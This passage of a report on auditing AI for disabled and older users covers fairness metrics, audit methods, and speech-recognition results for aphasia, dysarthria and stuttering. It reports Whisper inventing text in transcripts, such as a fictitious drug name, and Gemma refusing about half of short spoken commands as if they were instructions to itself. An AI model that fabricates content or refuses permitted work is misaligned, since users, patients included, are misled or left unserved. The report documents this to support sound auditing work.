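| Demographic parity (commands that get any response) | 100% against 100%: hides them | 100% against 100%: hides them |
| Equal opportunity (calls that wake the assistant) | 85% against 95%: shows a modest gap | 45% against 95%: catches them |
| Equal error rates | 15% against 5%: shows a gap but not who bears it | 55% against 5%: catches them |
| Worst-group performance | 15%: hides how bad it is | 55%: catches them |
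| Maximum error rate of 20% for every group | 15%: passes | 55%: fails |

Every rule in the table except demographic parity, which is the wrong rule for this product, reveals the 20 if the auditor separates them and hides them otherwise. A minimum standard prevents levelling down, but the company still passes it comfortably if the auditor averages the 20 with the 80. Equal usefulness and the accessibility score are also group averages and can hide people in the same way. A WCAG conformance check would miss the 20 however the auditor grouped them, because it does not test the speech recogniser.

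Individual fairness does not require dividing people into groups, but its result depends on how the auditor defines similarity. Suppose two people ask an assistant to turn on the kitchen light, and one of them has dysarthria. If the auditor compares how their voices sound, which fits the medical model of disability, the two people count as very different, and the assistant may obey one and ignore the other. If the auditor compares what they asked for, which fits the social model, they count as identical, and the assistant must serve both equally well.

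### Checking every subgroup

If the result depends on the grouping, an auditor could check as many groups as possible. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) distinguishes marginal fairness, which looks at one characteristic at a time, from intersectional fairness, which looks at combinations such as white women older than 60. A well-known rule of the second type comes from Michael Kearns and colleagues, and Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, write it as:

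|SP(S)| × Pr(x ∈ S) ≤ γ, for every subgroup S

SP(S) is the difference between the subgroup's rate of favourable decisions and everyone else's. Pr(x ∈ S) is the subgroup's share of the population, and γ is the most unfairness the auditor will tolerate. Multiplying the difference by the subgroup's share keeps an auditor from flagging a chance result in a handful of people. The rule suits decision systems that hold data on many characteristics, such as those used in lending.

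It also discounts serious harm to small groups. If it is applied to error rates in the speech example, the 20 users get a score of only 1 point, because their gap of 50 points is weighted by their 2% share of all users. A gap of 2 points that affected half of all users would get the same score. So does the full group of 100 disabled users, with a gap of 10 points and a 10% share. The score therefore does not distinguish harm spread over many people from harm concentrated on a few.

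Ferrara and colleagues quote a 2023 survey by Usman Gohar and Lu Cheng that made this criticism, and Ferrara's 2026 thesis reprints their paper. They propose to replace the weighting with a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from the assumption that there is no difference, SP(S) = 0, and works out the range of differences that would be consistent with the data. If the range excludes zero, the auditor reports a violation. For large groups, the 95% range is:

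SP(S) ± 1.96 × σ(S) / √n

SP(S) is now the difference measured in the test, n is the number of people tested, and σ(S) reflects how much the result would vary between samples. The formula is unreliable for small subgroups, so the method switches to a Bayesian estimate if fewer than 30 people inside or outside the subgroup got either decision. The estimate starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, then updates their plausibility using the observed counts. A computer then randomly draws many plausible pairs of rates, calculates the difference within each pair, and takes the middle 95% of those differences.

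Suppose each of the 1,000 users gives the assistant one command, and it fails for 11 of the 20 (55%) and for 5% of the rest. The failure rates differ by 50 percentage points, with a Bayesian range of about 30 to 70. Because the range excludes zero, the test reports a violation, even though the size-weighted rule had reduced the gap to 1 point. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses the same kind of range to build a score that counts only the part of the gap that chance cannot explain, which is about 30 points here.

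Ferrara and colleagues tested their method on two standard datasets, about income and reoffending, and found that no single value of γ separated the statistically significant differences from the others. The data covered race, age and sex, but not disability. A group of people with a rare disability can be too small for any difference to be significant, so a finding of "no violation" doesn't show whether the product is fair to them. In a very large group, even a trivial difference can be significant. Auditors therefore need to report the size of the gap as well as the test result.

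### Undisclosed disabilities and real differences

Trewin raises three objections to using demographic parity for disability. The first is that the auditor must know who is disabled, and many people have good reason not to say. She cites a field experiment in which job applications that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome got 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither was likely to affect the work. Leaving disability out of the data does not make a system fair. Five of the 50 disabled applicants in her example use a screen reader or magnifier. If the online test is not fully accessible, they take longer to finish, and a system that treats speed as a sign of skill will reject them even if it has no data on disability.

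Those five also illustrate her second objection, that a fair result for a group can hide discrimination against a smaller group within it. The employer satisfies demographic parity by interviewing one of the other 45. Trewin considers it impractical to test every disability subgroup because there are too many, with too little data on each.

Her third objection is that demographic parity can't allow for real differences. A haulage company hiring drivers may have to turn down a larger share of applicants with sight loss. Equal opportunity avoids this by comparing only people who could do the job, but it relies on a record of who could. Binns and Kirkham warn that such records may reflect exclusion, because the people counted as successful are those whom employers hired and whose workplaces suited them.

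Trewin sees more promise in individual fairness. An auditor could invent pairs of applicants with equal experience and test scores, vary only the details that a disability might affect, and check that the system treats both alike. Nobody would have to disclose a disability. But if the measure of similarity included the time taken on the test, a screen reader user who took longer would count as different from a faster applicant with the same score, and the rule would allow the system to rank the slower applicant lower.

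Disclosure is less of a problem than it seems for many audits. Someone testing a speech recogniser can recruit volunteers with dysarthria without knowing which customers have it. For audits that do need data about an organisation's own applicants or customers, Binns and Kirkham argue in reply to Trewin that European and British data protection law lets organisations collect disability data for fairness testing under certain conditions, such as for research. The law is much stricter about using a person's disability in a fully automated decision about them. This matters for Hardt and colleagues' method for achieving equalised odds, which adjusts a finished system's decisions separately for each group and so requires knowing each person's group.

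Hidden subgroups are a harder problem, but auditors do not have to test every diagnosis. They can group people by how they use the product, such as whether they use a screen reader or how clearly they speak. Grouping applicants by assistive technology would have revealed the problem with the online test in Trewin's example, though this approach would still miss a barrier that nobody had thought of.

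### Adjusting for one person or equalising groups

Even a perfect statistical rule might not match what disability law requires. Binns and Kirkham show that British law gives disabled people a right to reasonable accommodation, which it calls reasonable adjustment, but gives no such right on grounds such as race or sex. If a disabled person shows that a practice puts them at a substantial disadvantage, the organisation must take reasonable steps to remove that disadvantage. The law also lets organisations treat disabled people more favourably than others, whereas favouring one sex over the other is normally unlawful. Britain's highest court has said that the law "does not regard the differences between disabled people and others as irrelevant".

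Binns and Kirkham use the example of an employer whose AI system scores video interviews and gives low marks to people with speech impairments. The employer could adjust or discount an affected applicant's score. Making that adjustment has little to do with parity between groups, since an employer could interview disabled and non-disabled applicants at identical rates and still deny an adjustment to an applicant who needed one. In the speech example, typing might suit one of the 20, a switch another, and a personalised speech model a third. If all three got what they needed, their word error rate on the standard model would hardly matter to them, but an audit of that model would report the same failure as before.

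However, an employer usually has to adjust only for people whose disability it knows or ought to know about. Binns and Kirkham acknowledge that the law relies on individuals to complain and that many never do. An audit can find a problem without waiting for a complaint. Providers of services to the public also have to anticipate the needs of disabled customers they have never met, and group statistics can help them do so. Comparing groups is therefore a good way to discover that a product fails some people, even though it is a poor guide to what each of them needs.

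### Is fairness the right aim?

Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, argue that researchers should pursue justice instead of fairness. For them, this means asking who holds power over disabled people and whether a technology adds to that power. Drawing on Anna Lauren Hoffmann, they argue that fairness rules are meant to help disadvantaged people but leave the advantages of others unquestioned. They add that these rules need neatly defined categories, consider one identity at a time, and treat disadvantage as a lack of particular goods such as jobs.

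Bennett and Keyes's first case is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and movements. Doctors have tended to miss autism in girls and in children from ethnic minorities, so software trained on existing diagnoses will miss it too. Under a fairness rule, the remedy would be more varied training data. Bennett and Keyes argue that even a tool that was equally accurate for every group would strengthen psychiatrists' authority over autistic people. It would also attach a stigmatising label to more children at an earlier age, although it is uncertain whether early diagnosis helps them. Equalised odds doesn't capture this objection, because it compares how accurately the software labels each group without testing whether the label is worth having.

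Their second case is software that describes the world to blind people. A fairness audit might find that the software fails to recognise household objects common in poorer countries. Bennett and Keyes are more concerned that the software teaches users to trust an expensive commercial device over their own judgement, and that helping blind people becomes an excuse for developing facial recognition that police can also use.

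The argument is persuasive about systems that judge or label disabled people, but weaker for products they choose to use. The 20 speakers in the example want the assistant to understand them, and they need a measurement to show that it doesn't. They could not learn from a critique of power relations whether the next version was better. Bennett and Keyes themselves call fairness "an improvement over inaction". Binns and Kirkham, who share some of their doubts, think fairness methods can reduce harm where there is enough data, privacy is protected and wider reforms accompany them. The inventors of the formulas also made modest claims. Dwork and colleagues describe their work as "local", meaning it concerns one decision at a time, and note that fair local decisions do not necessarily add up to a just society.

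### How age differs

Age fits the formulas better than disability does in some respects. It is a single number, and companies often have their customers' dates of birth. But age is also continuous, and most of the group rules ignore this. Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds in a way that covers continuous characteristics. Among people for whom the right answer is the same, the system's decision should not depend on age. Auditors usually cut age into bands. The reoffending data Ferrara and colleagues used has a top band of "over 45", and the income data has one of "over 65".

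A wide age band can hide the oldest people, just as "disabled" hid the 20 speakers. Suppose 60% of a product's users over 65 are aged 66 to 75 and have a word error rate of 6%, 30% are aged 76 to 85 with a rate of 8%, and 10% are over 85 with a rate of 20%. The average for the band is 8%, which matches the middle group's rate but is less than half the rate for people over 85. An auditor with enough data could avoid this problem by plotting the error rate against age.

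Age also differs because anyone who lives long enough will be both young and old. If a speech recogniser always had a 5% error rate for 30-year-olds and a 10% error rate for 80-year-olds, two people who used it from 30 to 80 would get the same service over their lives. Someone who judges fairness over whole lives might consider that fair. The same reasoning does not excuse poor service to a person with lifelong cerebral palsy, who would never be in the better-served group.

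The lifetime argument is weaker for actual products. People who are 80 now had no such software when they were 30, so they get the worse service without ever having had the better one. Good service at 30 also doesn't help an 80-year-old who has fallen and can't make the assistant call for help. A lifetime view might justify a modest gap between young and old, but it can't justify service below the minimum a person needs.

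The law is also more tolerant of distinctions by age. Binns and Kirkham note that organisations in Britain normally cannot justify direct discrimination (treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic), but can sometimes do so for age. Disabled people have a right to reasonable adjustments, but old age alone does not give someone that right. An 80-year-old with lasting hearing loss that substantially affects daily life counts as disabled and can ask for an adjustment. Another 80-year-old whose sight, hearing and memory have each declined only slightly may struggle just as much with the same product and have no such right.

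## How are the audits carried out, and where do they go wrong?

Auditors use five main methods. They check an interface against accessibility criteria, compare error rates across groups in labelled data, send a chatbot pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, study a live platform through test or real accounts, or have disabled people lead the testing. Each method misses some kinds of failure entirely. A badly designed audit can also show a false gap or hide a real one.

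### Conformance audits

A conformance audit starts with a set of web pages or app screens and the list of WCAG criteria. A scanner loads each page and compares its code with a set of rules, which takes seconds and reliably finds problems such as an image with no text alternative. A person then checks what software is poor at detecting, such as whether the text alternative describes the image and whether an error message makes sense. Finally, a tester works through typical tasks with a screen reader, a switch or voice control. The audit produces a list of failures, each tied to a criterion and a place on the page.

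Scanning costs far less than the manual steps, so it matters how much a scan finds on its own. *Automated testing study identifies 57 percent of digital accessibility issues* (2021), from Deque, which sells scanning software, bases its figure on nearly 300,000 issues from over 2,000 audits. The A11Y Project's *Automated tools can ensure full accessibility compliance* cites a British government audit in which the best tools found 30–40% of known issues, and an expert's estimate that software can reliably test 25–33% of the WCAG guidelines.

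Some of the disagreement comes from people counting different things. Suppose a booking page has 49 low-contrast labels and one date picker that traps keyboard users. A scanner that finds only the labels finds 98% of the issues but only one of the two violated criteria, and it misses the failure that stops a blind customer from booking. Roselli (2025), in *Automated WCAG Testing Is Grrreat*, advises buyers to make vendors define "issues" and notes that a tool with no false alarms can still miss real problems.

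Chatbots are harder to check because the reply does not exist when the scanner loads the page. Silktide, an accessibility software company, adds that the same question can produce different replies, so auditors have no fixed reply to test and no agreed method. They can check a sample of saved conversations, but this only estimates how often replies fail, and a pass-or-fail standard was not designed to handle estimates.

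### Disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation of a speech recogniser needs recordings, a correct transcript of each, and a label for the speaker's group. The auditor runs the recordings through the software, compares its transcripts with the correct ones, and reports an error rate for each group.

The method cannot detect failures that happen before transcription. An auditor who uploads complete recordings may never trigger the mid-sentence cut-offs that Lin and colleagues describe. The choice of recordings also limits what an audit can find. Alsayegh and Masood started with 3,154 recordings of people with dysarthria and kept 732, mostly because they excluded anything shorter than three words. That suited their interest in connected speech, but it rules out single words such as "stop" and "yes", which are among the things people most need a voice assistant to understand.

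### Paired prompts

To test a chatbot for stereotyping, an auditor writes a set of scenarios, such as a request for career advice, and makes two versions of each. One might say "I am 34" and the other "I am 74". The auditor sends each version several times, because answers vary, and has someone score the answers without knowing which version produced them. The result is the average difference in score between the two versions. A third version with an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed, shows how much any extra information changes the answer.

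This method is good at showing that the detail caused the difference, but not that the difference is unfair. A chatbot should suggest step-free hotels to a wheelchair user, for example, but not a less ambitious career. The method also tests only the effect of what users say about themselves. Someone with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, may never mention it, even though it affects the spelling and word order of their messages.

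Repeating the same prompts doesn't make up for having too few of them. Twenty scenarios sent 50 times each produce 1,000 answers about only 20 situations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. When two models answer the same test, he also recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each question. The same technique suits paired prompts. If the scores within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference.

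### Audits of live platforms

Researchers outside a company can study its recommender system by creating test accounts. They give the accounts different ages, have them follow an identical script of searches and viewing times, and record what the platform shows each one. They can also post matching videos from different accounts on a platform such as TikTok and count how many people it shows each video to. To measure how much results differ by chance, they can compare two accounts with identical details.

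A scripted account can isolate one cause, but it does not reproduce a lifetime of tastes or the slower scrolling of someone with a tremor. If the platform infers age from behaviour and ignores the date of birth, accounts that behave identically will get the same recommendations and the audit will find no difference. Using data that volunteers share from their own accounts avoids this problem, but older and younger volunteers differ in many ways besides age, and a viewing history can reveal a person's illnesses. Platforms often forbid fake accounts, and they can change their software halfway through a study.

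### Testing led by disabled people

When disabled people lead the testing, they choose the tasks and what counts as success, whereas in the other methods researchers usually decide what to measure. The testers use their own equipment, and the results include how many tasks they completed, how long each took, and their accounts of what went wrong.

*Speech AI for All*, a proposal by Wenzel, Pradhan and colleagues for a 2026 research workshop, suggests measuring how often people give up and how many attempts they need before a command works. The workshop's organisers include deaf researchers, a person who stutters, and people who use devices to communicate. Counting abandoned tasks would capture frustration that a word error rate leaves out. Fatigue takes longer to appear, and Silktide notes that accessibility tests rarely run for more than one session.

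Ten testers can prove that a barrier exists but can't show how common it is. The people who volunteer may also be more confident with technology than those who don't.

### What went wrong in audits of speakers with aphasia

In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a conventional disaggregated evaluation and then tested how much its results depended on the auditors' choices. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recordings in which people retell stories and describe pictures. After filtering, they had 4,342 audio segments from 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 from 216 people without it. In October 2023 they sent the segments to speech recognition services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI.

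All six services made more errors for people with aphasia, with an average word error rate of 15%, compared with 7% for other speakers. Rev AI did best, at 12% compared with 6%, and Microsoft did worst, at 17% compared with 9%.

Mei and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,224 segments from each group, matched for age, gender, race, education, background noise and number of words. They describe the findings as consistent, and every service still did significantly worse for speakers with aphasia, but the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. This is probably partly because matching on word count favours people who can speak at length. Anomic aphasia, the mildest type, accounts for 42% of the segments from the five main types in the full sample and 52% in the matched one. Matching therefore reduced the severity of the aphasia in the sample as well as the unrelated differences between the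 groups.

The first pitfall they identify is relying on one way of cleaning the transcripts. Before counting errors, auditors usually remove punctuation and may also remove "um", word fragments and repetitions. One speaker began a sentence with "H- h- he he wanted to". If the correct transcript includes every sound and the software leaves some out, each omission counts as an error. With nothing removed, Rev AI had the highest error rate of the six services for speakers with aphasia, at 78%. With only filler words removed, it had the lowest, at 20%, and its gap from the comparison group fell from 36 points to 10. These rates are averages over segments, so they are higher than the figures above, which give longer segments more weight. Also removing fragments and repetitions made much less difference.

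Mei and colleagues asked people with aphasia which version of the transcripts they preferred. All six who answered chose the most thoroughly cleaned one, which they felt best reflected what they had meant to say. Some added that a verbatim record could help in therapy, where stammers and repetitions show progress. The main results use the version they preferred instead of a programmer's default, though six people from one support group can't represent everyone with aphasia.

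A second pitfall is treating everyone with aphasia as one group. The average of 15% conceals large differences between types:

| Group | People | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No aphasia | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global | 12 | 30.5% |

The best service also depends on the type of aphasia. OpenAI's Whisper ranked third of six for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, although the global aphasia ranking is based on only 12 people.

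Mei and colleagues also used a regression to separate the effect of aphasia from other influences. Aphasia added 6.6 points to the word error rate, other things being equal, and each extra percentage point of silence in a recording added about 0.2 points. Silence made up 30% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 18% of the others, which accounts for nearly 3 more points. Since long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, its full effect is probably larger than 6.6 points. In the same regression, error rates were also higher for elderly speakers than for young ones.

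The third pitfall they identify is using word error rate alone, which doesn't distinguish a misheard word from an invented sentence. In earlier work, the same team found that Whisper had inserted a drug called "Hyperactivated Antibiotics" into the transcript of someone describing an illness. In the new audit they confirmed 56 such inventions, all by Whisper, and 53 of them were in recordings of people with aphasia. That is at least 1.2% of those recordings and 0.2% of the others. A rate of 1% barely affects the average error rate, but it matters in medicine, where a tool built on Whisper had already transcribed more than 7 million visits to doctors.

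Mei and colleagues recommend that auditors ask the affected community how it wants its speech transcribed and report results under several cleaning rules. They also recommend breaking groups down by type and severity, accounting for silence and noise, and publishing several measures, including a rate of invented text.

Two choices in the study make the services look better than many users would find them. The researchers excluded any segment containing a word that could not be written in ordinary spelling, so the hardest speech is missing. They also replaced the default Google and Microsoft models, which had error rates of 57% and 79%, because Google's often returned nothing and Microsoft's stopped during long pauses. The replacements allowed a fairer comparison of what the companies could offer, but developers who kept the defaults would have given users the worse models.

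### An age gap that was not about age

Fair-speech is a public dataset built to test speech recognition for bias. It contains 56 hours of commands spoken to smart speakers by 593 people, who reported their age, gender, ethnicity, first language and economic background. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) tested three speech recognition models on it and found that error rates were higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group.

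This result is strange because voices change little in middle age. Herron and colleagues suspected that the age groups differed in other ways, so they compared only people who matched on everything except age. The age effect disappeared, along with most of a large gap between men and women, but every model still had higher error rates for Black speakers.

An uneven mix of speakers can produce a false age gap quite easily. Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 20% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers, whatever their age. If 60% of the people aged 31 to 45 in a dataset are Black and 20% of those aged 18 to 30 are, the averages are:

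Ages 31 to 45: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%

Ages 18 to 30: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

An auditor who looked only at age would report a four-point gap that has nothing to do with age. Herron and colleagues suggest comparing middle-aged groups as a check. If two of them get very different results, the auditor should look for an imbalance before drawing conclusions about other groups.

Matching leaves fewer people in each comparison, so a real but small age effect could disappear along with a false one. Fair-speech also can't show how well the models serve older people, because it contains no old adults. Herron and colleagues report that published studies have produced conflicting results on whether speech recognition works better for older or younger adults, and they attribute many such conflicts to differences in method.

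They recommend removing speakers with extremely high error rates, on the grounds that something peculiar to the person may explain the errors. That can reduce noise in a study of ethnicity, but it is risky in an audit of disability because those speakers may be the ones the audit needs to find.

### How much can eight speakers show?

Alsayegh and Masood's 732 recordings come from TORGO, a dataset with only eight speakers who have dysarthria. If a recogniser fails on one recording of a person, it will probably do badly on that person's other recordings, so each new one adds less information than a recording of somebody new. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

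DEFF = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of recordings per speaker, and ρ is the correlation between error rates on recordings of the same speaker. It is 0 if they are no more alike than recordings of different people, and 1 if they are identical. With 91.5 recordings per speaker and an assumed correlation of 0.3:

DEFF = 1 + 90.5 × 0.3 ≈ 28

732 / 28 ≈ 26

The 732 recordings therefore carry about as much information as 26 recordings of 26 different people. For AssemblyAI's service, the published results imply an average word error rate of 27% over all the recordings, with a standard deviation of 32 points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated both ways, is:

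Treating all recordings as independent: 27% ± 1.96 × 32 / √732, or about 25% to 29%

Allowing for the design effect: 27% ± 1.96 × 32 / √26, or about 15% to 39%

The second interval is more than five times as wide. Recording more speakers would narrow it, but recording the same eight for longer would barely help, because with this correlation eight people can never provide more information than 8 / 0.3, or about 27, independent recordings.

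The assumed correlation is reasonable for these data. AssemblyAI's results for each speaker imply a correlation of about 0.5 across all eight speakers, who range from mildly to severely affected, and about 0.16 among the four with severe dysarthria. Those four had an average error rate of 52%. The interval around that average is 48% to 56% if their 284 recordings are treated as independent, but 32% to 71% if it is based on the four speakers' own averages. Alsayegh and Masood ran no significance tests, partly because they had so few severely affected speakers. The service clearly failed these four people, since even the lowest of their average error rates was 36%, but it is uncertain how well the 52% figure describes anyone else.

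The same mistake occurs in tests of language models, where many questions may be about the same passage of text. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the margin of error on one reading test. The remedy is well known, and *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, describes every method it uses as decades old.

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

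n > 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

δ is the gap the auditor wants to detect and σ is how much speakers within a group vary. The values of z set the risks of a false alarm and of missing a real gap, and are usually 1.96 and 0.84. For a gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15 points, an audit needs about 35 speakers per group. Halving the gap to 5 points raises that to about 141.

Few datasets of disabled speakers are large enough for a reliable audit. *SpeechDx* (2026), a collection of clinical speech tests, lists 15 people with cerebral palsy in the UASpeech dataset, 16 with Parkinson's disease in MDVR-KCL and 37 who stutter in KSoF. All 37 had been through therapy to make their speech more fluent, so they may not represent people who stutter but haven't had such therapy.

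Researchers therefore keep using recordings of the same people. *DARS* (2026) and *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) both use TORGO to train speech recognition on artificial dysarthric speech. TORGO has only eight dysarthric speakers, so even if ten such studies reach the same result, it may hold only for those eight people. The second study tests on a speaker whose recordings were all left out of training, which comes closer to measuring how the system would work for a new user.

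### Why disability labels are scarce

Dysarthria affects about 170 people in 100,000, so an auditor who recruited at random would need more than 20,000 people to find 35 with the condition. Companies with millions of users have enough users with dysarthria but rarely know who they are. Many people keep a disability private for fear of discrimination. European and British law allows organisations to collect the information for fairness testing only under certain conditions, so a cautious company may find it easier not to ask.

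Where labels exist, they may be unreliable. Alsayegh and Masood say TORGO's severity categories do not come from a standard clinical assessment, and they treat the categories as rough rankings. *SpeechDx*, however, says a speech-language pathologist assessed each speaker using a standard clinical assessment.

Auditors can recruit through clinics and support groups, as AphasiaBank and similar archives do. This produces detailed labels, but it is slow and favours people who are in treatment and well enough to take part. Auditors can also group recordings by something measurable, such as the share of silence, without asking about disability. Herron and colleagues cite research in which software found badly served groups by itself. However, these groups may not match any condition that people recognise. A company that sorts its customers this way may also end up inferring their disabilities without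 their consent.

Artificial voices avoid the need for personal data and let an auditor change one feature of a voice while keeping the words the same. But a synthesiser can only imitate the speakers it was trained on. If it was trained on the eight dysarthric speakers in TORGO, thousands of new recordings will still reflect only those eight people.

### Who commissions audits, and who sees the results?

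Companies carry out or pay for many audits of their own products. Unlike outsiders, they have access to usage logs and unreleased models, and they can fix what they find. They can also choose which results to publish. Mei and colleagues report that speech recognition companies increasingly publish comparisons with their competitors, and warn that these may be cherry-picked. Such comparisons rarely account for pauses or background noise.

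Website owners usually commission conformance audits for their own use. Deque's study pooled more than 2,000 of them in anonymised form, so disabled customers can't use it to find out which sites to avoid.

An audit by an outside firm is not necessarily independent. Adience's *Comparing automated accessibility tools* (2026) is labelled "an independent assessment" and compares five scanners. AudioEye, which makes one of them, hosts the report, and AudioEye's *Study* cites it as evidence that the company's scanner finds up to 2.5 times as many WCAG issues as its competitors. That may be true, but to judge it, a buyer would need to know who paid for the report, who chose the test pages, and whether Adience could have published an unfavourable result.

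University researchers have less reason to flatter a product. Mei and colleagues, whose funders include Mastercard and the Pulitzer Center, also published their code so that others can check the work. But academics have an incentive to find large gaps, which are easier to publish than findings of no difference. Their audits are also slow. Mei and colleagues collected their transcripts in October 2023 and presented the results in June 2026, by which time Google had released two newer versions of the model they tested. A company can reply to almost any academic audit that it has since improved the product, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it has unless someone runs the test again.

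## How well does speech recognition understand people with speech disabilities?

Speech recognition now makes few mistakes for many people with mild speech impairments, but gets most words wrong for people with severe ones. Between those extremes, accuracy depends heavily on whether developers trained the software on similar voices.

### How a recogniser turns sound into words

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into slices a small fraction of a second long. A neural network called an encoder turns each slice into numbers that describe its sound, and a decoder turns the numbers into text. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) compares two designs. CTC models choose text mainly from the sound at each moment. Autoregressive models, such as OpenAI's Whisper, write one piece of text at a time and use the text so far to help choose the next piece.

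The autoregressive design helps when a passing lorry drowns out a word, because the rest of the sentence usually shows what the word was. It helps less when most of the sentence is slurred, since the model then has little reliable text to work from. The software can also cut off people who speak slowly or who stutter and have blocks, which are silences before or inside a word.

When a speaker repeats sounds, a model may turn the fragments into words the speaker didn't say. In the test by Toyin and colleagues, one speaker said "I had the th- the th- th- therapy". NVIDIA's Canary, which was the best of the 11 models at recovering what speakers meant, transcribed this as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat".

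### Dysarthria

Alsayegh and Masood grouped the eight TORGO speakers by how severe their dysarthria was. The first two columns of percentages give the best and worst average results among the eight commercial services, and the last two pool all the services:

| Severity | Speakers | Lowest WER | Highest WER | Sentences with no errors | Sentences with a WER of 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
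| Mild | 2 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 87% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 43% | 5% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 10% | 28% |

With so few speakers, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the services clearly did worse with severely affected speakers than with mildly affected ones. For the two mildly affected people, seven of the eight services got no more than about 3% of words wrong. For the four severely affected people, the services transcribed one sentence in ten perfectly and more than one in four completely wrongly, so a user could not count on any particular request being transcribed correctly.

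Four of the eight services, the GPT-4o and Gemini models, are large language models that accept sound as well as text. On severe dysarthria they did no better than the best conventional recognisers, although their training on text might be expected to help them work out unclear words. They also made stranger errors. When one woman said "Usually minus several buttons", GPT-4o returned "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. It switched to another language on 38 of the 284 severe recordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,000 words for an eight-word sentence.

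A short instruction to transcribe the English speech word for word prevented most of the drift into other languages. It cut GPT-4o's word error rate (WER) on severe dysarthria from 60% to 55%, and longer instructions warning that the speech might be slurred cut it to 53%. The Gemini models rarely changed language and gained no consistent benefit. On moderate dysarthria, the longest instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER from 22.5% to 27%, so adding such a prompt for every user may make a product worse for some.

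Telling a model about the speaker's disability does not help much either. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. They gave the models each speaker's diagnosis and a clinician's ratings of features such as breathiness and imprecise consonants. This information made little difference to some models and raised the error rates of others. In further checks on two models, another person's clinical details worked no worse than the speaker's own, and unrelated text raised error rates almost as much.

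Google's Gemma-4-12B performed particularly badly when the prompt included clinical details. It refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, compared with 2.4% without those details. It refused 52% of the short commands to a digital assistant because it treated them as instructions to itself, replying "I cannot fulfill this request". With this model, describing their disability would have made users less likely to be understood, though they might reasonably expect it to help.

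### Stuttering

In *Lost in Transcription* (March 2024), Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues tested six speech recognisers on 1,373 utterances from FluencyBank, an archive of people who stutter, recorded reading aloud and in interviews. For comparison, they removed the stutters from the transcripts and had a synthetic voice read the result. The average word error rate was 28% for the real speakers and 10.5% for the synthetic voice. Whisper did best, at 12% and 6%, and IBM's service did worst, at 48% and 17%.

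Every recogniser did worse on the real speakers, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of stuttering because a synthetic voice has no unfamiliar accent, room noise or mumbling.

Mujtaba and colleagues also added artificial stutters to audiobook recordings to find out which kinds cause the most errors. Stretched sounds raised the average WER the most, from 8% to 47%. Pauses inside words raised it from 5% to 17%, mostly because of IBM's service. The other five services stayed below 10%.

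Toyin and colleagues used real stuttering and found almost the opposite for stretched sounds, which caused the fewest errors. Repetitions of several syllables or of part of a syllable caused the most. The results probably differ because the artificial stutters stretched sounds to between 5 and 25 times their normal length. The real recordings are the better guide to what people experience, and the disagreement is a reason for caution about software trained only on artificial stuttering. For example, *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) reports that training Whisper on synthetic stuttered speech made it more accurate on both stuttered and fluent speech. That is encouraging, but results could differ in a test with people who stutter.

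Apple had by then studied the problem in its own products. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how badly a consumer speech system served people who stutter and to fix it, starting with a survey of 61 of them. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, who cite the study, report word error rates of up to 49% for severe stuttering, and say that many people are cut off mid-command or give up on voice interfaces.

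Apple describes three remedies that suit a product already on sale. According to Mujtaba and colleagues, Apple's researchers trained the recogniser further on speech from people who stutter, removed disfluencies from its transcripts, and changed how it handles the end of an utterance. Apple tested these ordinary engineering changes before most of the studies described here.

Accuracy still varies widely between models. In the 2026 test, when Toyin and colleagues counted only what speakers had meant to say, Canary got 14% of words wrong and Whisper's large-v3 model 16%. Five of the 11 models had error rates above 34%. The researchers used all 11 open-source models without adjustment, so the test shows what a developer would get from downloading one.

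### Is a repeated syllable an error?

Those percentages depend on what counts as the right answer. A verbatim transcript records every repetition and fragment, and an intended transcript records what the speaker was trying to say. Someone dictating an article usually wants the intended version, while a speech therapist may need the verbatim one to see which words cause difficulty. The choice changes which recogniser looks best:

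| Model | WER, intended transcript | WER, verbatim transcript |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary (autoregressive) | 13.9% (1st of 11) | 22.0% (2nd) |
| Whisper large-v3 (autoregressive) | 16.1% (2nd) | 25.0% (3rd) |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% (5th) | 17.2% (1st) |

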